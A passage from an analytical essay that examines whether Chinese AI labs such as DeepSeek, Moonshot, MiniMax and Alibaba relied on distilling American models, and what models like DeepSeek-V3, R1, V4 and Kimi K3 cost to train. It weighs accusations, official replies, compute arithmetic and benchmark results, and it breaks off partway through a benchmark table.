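
Distillation is also limited on long tasks, because the teacher's examples start from situations the teacher got into, while a student working alone makes its own mistakes and ends up in situations the examples never covered. If the student strays from the teacher's path at just 1% of steps, it has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without straying. To learn to recover, it needs practice on its own attempts. Ho cites Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, as saying that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A laboratory that distills a rival's model therefore still has to build practice tasks and pay for that training.

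### How much compute distillation saves

Ho tried to use such results to estimate the factor by which distillation reduces pre-training compute. On MATH, the Qwen students needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than undistilled models with the same scores, but on GPQA Diamond they needed only several times less. He distrusted the estimate because it varied so much with the test, so he looked instead for cases in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across a broad range of tests.

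Ho's strongest example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. That is reasonable if the other models were not distilled. But many open models also train on stronger models' answers. If these did, the comparison leaves out what distillation contributed to them, and the true factor could be higher.

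OpenAI's mini models are his other case. They run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other benchmarks. Their saving is also in parameters, which Ho admits he doesn't know how to convert into training compute.

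He concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broad skills several-fold, but less than tenfold, and saves much more for a company that cares about only a few skills. A more exact number would be hard to defend on this evidence. If the saving were fourfold, for example, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need another factor of 2.5 from better research or from being some months late.

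None of these figures includes the compute used to build the teacher model. Some forms of distillation are also impossible for outsiders who buy answers from a finished product. Meta, for example, trained some Llama 4 models at the same time as the much larger model they learned from, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the larger one.

### The accusations against the Chinese laboratories

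Suspicion of DeepSeek predates R1. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI took its complaint to a House committee in a February 2026 memo, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Lawfare noted that Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

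Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributes over 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against a marking scheme. Moonshot allegedly targeted coding, data analysis, vision and the use of computers and other tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax allegedly concentrated on coding and tools, and when Anthropic released a new model during its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

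In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the main targets were software engineering and multi-step work with tools.

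In its February post, Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories with high confidence. But most of the evidence is in its own records, and it has an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic competes with the laboratories and supports export controls on chips, and it argues in the same post that people wrongly take the Chinese laboratories' progress as proof that the controls have failed.

Some commentators have exaggerated the numbers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Michael Horowitz attributes all 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, about a hundred times as many as Anthropic attributed to the company. In the same article, Chris McGuire writes that distillation saves DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars", without showing how he reached that figure.

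The US government took up the accusation in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios doubted that the distilled models' abilities would last as American companies got better at detecting distillation. He later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that K3 is weak at hacking tasks, which would be expected if the accusation were true, because Anthropic blocks those tasks for ordinary users.

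On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official version of this view, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

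The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. Some even came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended. The agencies may have meant later updates that DeepSeek released under the same names, but models released after R1 could not have contributed to the original scores that moved Nvidia's share price. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of one of them were available in time.

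### What DeepSeek and Chinese officials replied

DeepSeek answered the accusation about OpenAI during peer review of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published in September 2025. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web text and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was already there.

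Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But DeepSeek also said that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them.

AI-written answers on the web could have helped R1's reinforcement learning. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's reviewers, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that training can move a correct answer to first place if it is already among the model's top 15 guesses. The AI-written answers may have put more correct answers among those guesses. But other companies, including Meta, were training on the same web at about the same time, so this accidental help is unlikely to explain why V3 needed a tenth of Llama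 3.1 405B's compute.

R1-Zero is better evidence in DeepSeek's favor than the denial is. It scored 77.9% on AIME with no worked solutions to copy. DeepSeek then used thousands of example conversations, further fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning to make R1 readable and useful for other work, and R1 scored 79.8%. Even if all the added examples had come from OpenAI, they could hardly account for more than the roughly two-point gain on this test. They could have mattered more for writing and general conversation, where no program can check the answer.

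The denial also concerns only OpenAI's reasoning examples and R1, so it doesn't cover ordinary answers, other companies' models or anything DeepSeek trained later. Ho mentions independent evidence from comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse. It suggests that DeepSeek moved from training on text from OpenAI's models to training on text from Google's Gemini. He is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and two models could also sound alike because they learned from the same AI-written web pages.

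Chinese officials have mostly defended the practice. In July 2026 the commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique commonly used worldwide, accused the United States of defending a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

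The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic says so in its own post. But whether a company was entitled to use a teacher model doesn't affect how much the teacher helped. The claim about American companies matters more, because if they also learn from Chinese models, both sides benefit, though a leader has less to gain from a weaker teacher. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but he offers them only as hearsay.

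### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Better evidence that distillation is widespread in China comes from the people who do it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a report of 17 November, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that the practice has spread from academic experiments into industry, where companies have built software to automate it and specialist workers prepare the training material.

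The cases are small in scale. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and put together 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

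A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to a company short of chips because it can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to distill American models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete.

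The documents show that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, often openly, but not how much of the leading Chinese models' ability comes from doing so. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

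### Could the alleged exchanges explain the results?

One can at least check whether the alleged volumes are large enough for distillation. Lambert suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange, and the table multiplies Anthropic's counts by that figure. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into the Qwen models.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Relative to the R1-to-Qwen data |
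|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 times |

These figures are rough upper limits on the amount of useful text, because they include the questions and many answers that a developer would throw away. Even so, MiniMax and Alibaba would have had far more than DeepSeek needed to bring a Qwen model close to R1 in mathematics. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and Ho agrees. The alleged volume is large enough to matter for MiniMax and Alibaba, and probably for Moonshot.

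DeepSeek's is much smaller, at 150,000 exchanges. That is about a ten-thousandth of V3's pre-training text by volume, and fewer than a fifth as many examples as the R1-to-Qwen set. Imitating that text could improve a few skills, but it could not give a model of V3's size its general ability.

The 150,000 alleged exchanges could have had the most effect if DeepSeek used them for grading. To train the reward model that judged how helpful R1's answers were, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 compare each pair four times, for a total of 264,000 judgments. The alleged exchanges are more than half that number. If most of them were used for grading, Claude could have had a real influence on what a DeepSeek model learned to count as a good answer, without writing any of the answers.

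But Anthropic can count only the use of Claude, and DeepSeek could have taken much more from OpenAI's models in 2024. The case that R1's reasoning was DeepSeek's own work therefore depends more on R1-Zero than on Anthropic's low count.

The same arithmetic weakens the agencies' complaint about DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. At the $6 per million tokens that Epoch AI lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.5 billion tokens cost $9,000. Even Alibaba's alleged 288 billion would cost about $1.7 million. Adding the price of the answers would barely change DeepSeek's figure. The figure omits the cost of building the teacher model, which no Anthropic customer pays in full.

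The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to use its data. V3's main training stage alone took about 54 days, and K3 is a much larger model. The data could have shaped K3's post-training, where a few billion tokens can make a large difference, but it could hardly have affected pre-training.

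### V4's distillation from its own specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* also uses the word "distillation" for a step that involves no rival's model. The report says DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. It fine-tuned each specialist on selected examples, then trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek had used for R1. DeepSeek then trained a single model to combine the specialists' abilities.

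In this last step, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teachers supply probabilities for each token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured as

difference = sum over all tokens of q × ln(q ÷ p),

where q is the probability the student gives a token and p is the teacher's. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. A student that gives each 50% has a difference of 0.51. If it moves to 80% and 20%, the difference falls to 0.04. Because the student works on its own text, it gets corrections in the situations it actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. This avoids the main weakness of copying finished answers.

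The calculation needs the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which DeepSeek has for its own models but Anthropic's customers don't have for Claude. V4's distillation is therefore not an admission of what the Americans allege. DeepSeek could still have used answers from a rival's model among the examples for fine-tuning the specialists. Judging by date, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported two months before V4 came out would also fit best at that stage.

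### ByteDance, which reportedly abstained

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, may have refused to distill, which would make it a useful comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers in 2023 to train on rivals' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance does not appear in Anthropic's accusations or the September advisory. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's models.

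One would expect this if distillation gave those companies a substantial advantage. But ByteDance chose its policy, so the comparison is less informative than a natural experiment, in which something outside the company would have determined the policy. The companies that overtook ByteDance may also just have had better researchers. DeepSeek is one of those companies, and most of what made V3 cheap is described in papers that ByteDance could read.

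## What the cheap models cost in full

Any estimate of how much DeepSeek saved depends on which costs are counted, and people who disagree about the low-cost models often count different ones. Those who credit DeepSeek's research usually cite the cost of V3's final training run. Those who think compute determines who leads count everything a laboratory spends on chips. The American security agencies want to add the cost of distilled data.

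The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.576 million figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes or changes one part of a design to see what it contributes.) The figure also excludes wages, data and any chips used for other work.

Even the cost of a final training run depends on the rental price assumed for a GPU-hour. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compares V3's cost with an estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B from Stanford's AI Index. That is 30 times V3's figure, but Llama used only 11 times as many GPU-hours. The rest of the difference comes from the price per GPU-hour, which works out at about $5.50 for Llama.

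### Post-training and R1's $294,000

By DeepSeek's count, V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. The experience of other teams suggests that this covers only the runs that DeepSeek kept. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open American model, describes how its developers chose one setting for fine-tuning, the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the model. They tried four values at once, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours:

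4 × 256 × 36 ≈ 37,000 GPU-hours.

That is seven times the reported total for V3's post-training, and it covers only one setting at one stage. The developers gave their costs in days instead of dollars because they thought a single dollar figure would be unrepresentative. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects says that his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models for an earlier project, Tülu 3, and that a count like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. V3's total also leaves out the early R1 model that supplied some of V3's post-training data.

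DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1 itself in September 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper. Jacobs, in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, reported that this covered 80 hours of training on 512 H800 chips, and many others repeated the claim. That much training comes to only 40,960 GPU-hours, or about $82,000 at $2 an hour. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists what made up the rest.

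| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (512 chips for 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 chips for 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

More than two-thirds of R1's total went on R1-Zero, the experimental version, so the total includes one large experiment, unlike V3's. It leaves out earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. It also leaves out V3, although Guo and colleagues state that they built R1 on V3's base model. With V3 included, the final runs behind R1 cost about $5.9 million.

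The disclosure also shows how poorly a count of operations predicts the cost of reinforcement learning. Before DeepSeek published its figures, Epoch AI had put R1's additional training at about $1 million. It assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers at every step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, when the real number was 512. With so many fewer answers, the true cost should have been far below $294,000. R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers in all. Taking Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer and its estimate of 8 operations per parameter for each token, the run needed

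5.3 million × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours and averaged about 17 trillion operations per second per chip, a twentieth of the speed DeepSeek reached in V3's pre-training. Epoch AI had dismissed such low speeds as unrealistic. The speed was probably low because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. R1-Zero's training used about 0.2% as many FLOP as V3's, but nearly 4% as many GPU-hours. As laboratories shift more of their training to reinforcement learning, estimates based on FLOP will understate their spending by more.

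### Experiments and failed runs

Lambert estimated that the experiments behind V3's pre-training used two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported for the model, which would cost $11 million to $22 million at the same GPU rental price. He had no inside information and based this on common practice. Laboratories typically test ideas in thousands of runs on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then try the most promising ones at larger sizes. Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a thousand such runs use less than 4% of the compute in V3's final run. The larger tests cost far more. DeepSeek's bigger trial of multi-token prediction cost about $220,000 with its comparison run, and the amount Lambert estimated would pay for 50 to 100 trials of that size.

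Actual accounts are better evidence, and two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had to publish theirs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of the two companies' reported spending on research and development compute over a year went to the final training runs of their released models. They compared the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

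| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of V3's research compute went to the final run, which cost $5.576 million. If the share was the same as at MiniMax, the total would be about $25 million. It would be about $45 million at Zhipu AI's share and $58 million at OpenAI's. Adding the final run to Lambert's estimate gives $17 million to $28 million. A fair guess is therefore that V3's full compute cost was in the tens of millions of dollars, several times the cost of the final run and far below a billion.

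The shares are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each model's training compute by assuming that chips ran at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. If DeepSeek had not published its GPU-hours, the same method would have given a range of $2.6 million to $12 million for V3's final run. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and the estimate for it ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research spending on them.

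OpenAI's share depends on a guess about its accounting. The company told investors that its 2024 costs would include $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $3 billion, and final runs' share would fall from 9.6% to about 8%. All three shares are of spending. Final runs make up a larger share of computing operations, because waiting, debugging and failed jobs leave chips idle more often during experiments.

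Denain and Wu looked at whether followers spend less on experiments because they can see what worked for the leaders. Their data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they cannot show whether copying reduces the need for experiments. MiniMax put a smaller share of its spending into experiments than OpenAI did, and Anthropic accused it of the largest distillation campaign of the three laboratories in its February post. But Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would be too without its video models. The data do show that a follower still has to pay for a great many experiments.

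If experiments multiply every company's costs by between four and ten, counting them raises the cost of both V3 and its American rivals. V3 then costs far more than $5.6 million, but it is still much cheaper than its rivals. It would lose that advantage only if DeepSeek spent far more on experiments, relative to its final training runs, than the three companies whose spending is known.

### Staff, data and a year's accounts

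Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 139 people at that pay would cost $14 million to $28 million a year, several times the rent for V3's final run. Senior researchers presumably earn more. Lambert guessed that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, mostly because of chips.

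The published accounts make that guess look reasonable. Epoch AI split three companies' spending into categories, using the two share listings and press reports about Anthropic's finances. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Zhipu AI, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
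| Staff | – | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 2,900 (including staff) | 86 | 48 |
| **Total** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |

At these rates, MiniMax would spend about $420 million in a full year and Zhipu AI about $620 million. Lambert's figure falls between the two. These companies may differ from DeepSeek, and 2025 was a more expensive year than 2024, but the comparison suggests what a Chinese lab that trains competitive models costs to run. Anthropic spent 15 to 25 times as much, though its figures are less certain because they come from late projections reported in the press.

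Outsiders know least about the cost of data. DeepSeek has not said what it pays for text or for the people who check it. The $10,000 for R1's fine-tuning data covers only chip time, although *DeepSeek-R1* says human annotators verified some of the examples. If DeepSeek bought answers from American models on the scale Anthropic alleges, they would add only thousands of dollars.

### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

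The largest figure in the debate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's fall, its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it in 2023 and funded it. The two used them for trading, research, training and answering customers' questions.

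SemiAnalysis accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million as the chip cost of V3's pre-training run, but likened quoting it as the full cost to pricing a product by one of its parts. That criticism is sound. The firm's own estimates are harder to assess because they come from a proprietary model of chip shipments that it sells to clients.

Patel and colleagues say they are "confident" only that DeepSeek and its parent had spent well over $500 million on hardware, about a third of the headline figure of $1.6 billion. They list 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves some 30,000 of the 50,000 chips. These are presumably H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and DeepSeek had more of them on order. The $1.6 billion works out at $32,000 per chip. That is plausible for H100 servers, since Lambert priced each H100 at $30,000, but probably too much for H20 servers. The article also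 gives no period for the $944 million, so it could be the running cost of one year or of several.

Figures that DeepSeek later published undercut one of the firm's inferences. The first R1 paper did not mention compute, and Patel and colleagues wrote that this was because the numbers would reveal more chips than DeepSeek had admitted to having. The published total was 147,000 GPU-hours, which the 2,048 chips used for V3 could supply in three days. R1's final training therefore did not require a large hidden fleet, but the total leaves out most of the experiments, so it does not refute the estimate of 50,000 chips.

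### Why the usual comparisons mislead

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 is rent for one training run that lasted about two months. The $1.6 billion that critics often present as V3's true cost is the purchase price of equipment that will be used for years, both for many models and for High-Flyer's trading. A fleet of 50,000 chips offers 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's reported training took 2.8 million, or 0.6% of that. Adding the two sums would also count the same chips twice, because a rent of $2 an hour already includes a share of their purchase price.

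Hardware ownership is a poor measure of spending because some laboratories own almost no hardware. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports from the prospectus that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, which the company calls a "light-asset" strategy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not own significant amounts of AI compute in 2024 either. OpenAI spent $5 billion that year renting chips for research and training, yet it would look far cheaper than DeepSeek if only server purchases were counted.

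DeepSeek's admirers also compare unlike costs when they set the $5.6 million rent for V3's final run against an American company's whole budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That is about 9,000 times the rent for V3's final run, but the ratio doesn't measure efficiency, because OpenAI's money pays for experiments, future models and answering more than a billion users.

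A fair comparison sets final runs against final runs and research compute against research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours, or 31 to 142 times V3's total, though GPT-4.5 was also a stronger model. On research compute, OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Zhipu AI and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

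In July 2026, the bank UBS estimated that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones (reported in Li, 2026, *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*). Li's article doesn't explain the method or specify which costs the estimate includes. A tenth is close to the ratio between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so the estimate may be about right for final runs.

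### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4

In November 2025, CNBC reported that training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost about $4.6 million. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* notes that the figure came from a single unnamed source. A few days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said on Reddit that it "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments", according to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. KMJournal reports that Moonshot said it had used H800s, the same chip DeepSeek used.

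The figure is believable as the price of a final pre-training run. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the underlying model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which imply

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

slightly less than V3. If Moonshot's chips worked as fast as DeepSeek's, pre-training took 2.4 million GPU-hours, which cost $4.8 million at $2 an hour. So the unnamed source may have been quoting the same kind of number as DeepSeek's. It would then leave out most or all of the later training that turned K2 into a reasoning model, as well as the research that Yang mentioned.

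DeepSeek disclosed V4's size and training text, but the V4 report, unlike V3's, does not name the chips used for training, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. American officials assert that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which the United States bans from sale to China. McGuire cites no evidence beyond their statements. If they are right, the export controls constrained DeepSeek less than its official chip supply would suggest, and V4 is a weaker test of what a laboratory can do without good hardware. A rent of $2 an hour would also be the wrong price, since Blackwells are faster and smuggled ones probably cost more than legal ones.

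The models can be compared by the amount of computation they used. The table shows what each model's pre-training would have cost on rented H800s running at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3. Only V3's row is based on real GPU-hours, and the Kimi K3 rows use assumed amounts of training text.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H800 GPU-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
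|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $16 million |
| Kimi K3, with K2's amount of text | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $16 million |
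| Kimi K3, with V4-Pro's amount of text | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 million | $33 million |

Nothing in DeepSeek's report supports the $5.6 million training cost that people also cite for V4. The figure appears to be V3's. V4-Pro took three times as much compute as V3, so to train it for $5.6 million on H800s, DeepSeek would have had to rent them for about 70 cents an hour. Even an estimate of $16 million would leave out the cost of V4-Flash, the specialist models that DeepSeek trained and then merged, and the serious training failure in 2025 that 36Kr reported.

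### Kimi K3

Moonshot has published neither a cost for Kimi K3 nor the figures needed to calculate one. 华尔街见闻 supposes that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, meaning thousands of Hopper-class chips but no large installation of Nvidia's newest systems. That is consistent with the computing time K3 would have needed if it was trained on as much text as V4-Pro. The total would be 17 million GPU-hours, which 8,000 H800s could supply in about three months. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would have taken most of a year.

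Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said early in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). But extra compute probably contributed at least as much to K3 as efficiency did. According to Kimi's announcement, the new design turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. K3's training compute was at least 3.3 times K2's, unless K3 was trained on less text, and seven times K2's if it was trained on as much text as V4-Pro.

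K3 was also the first of these models to approach frontier prices. R1 launched at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. K3 costs $15, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Fortune contrasts K3's price with those of two other Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 at $0.87.

K3's price advantage over the American models shrinks further in use because it generates so many tokens. It produced about 130 million on the Artificial Analysis index tests, twice the median for other models. Taboga reports that running the whole set cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5, which score a little below K3, cost only $712 and $640, less than a third as much.

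Investors seem to have treated R1 and K3 differently. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in the days around the market reaction to R1 in January 2025. Around K3's release, they fell 4.6%, while Zhipu AI's fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%. Taboga reads this as a sign that R1 made investors doubt the demand for chips, whereas K3, which came with no claim of cheap training, mainly threatened other Chinese laboratories. The comparison is loose, since company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices in July 2026.

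K3's price is no better a guide to its training cost than V3's was. Moonshot lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted the model, so it had a reason to charge more regardless of what it had spent on training. Soon after the release, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

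## How close the cheap models come to the frontier

A low training cost matters little unless the model is nearly as good as the expensive ones. The best Chinese models are within a few points of the American leaders on older tests, especially in mathematics, but they are often far behind on newer tests and on long programming and hacking tasks. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from about three to eight months, depending on the model and the tests.

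### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4 Pro

In its own report on V4, DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated the Pro version in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains and estimated a lag of about eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, that month.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
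|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Programming | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Programming | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
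| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
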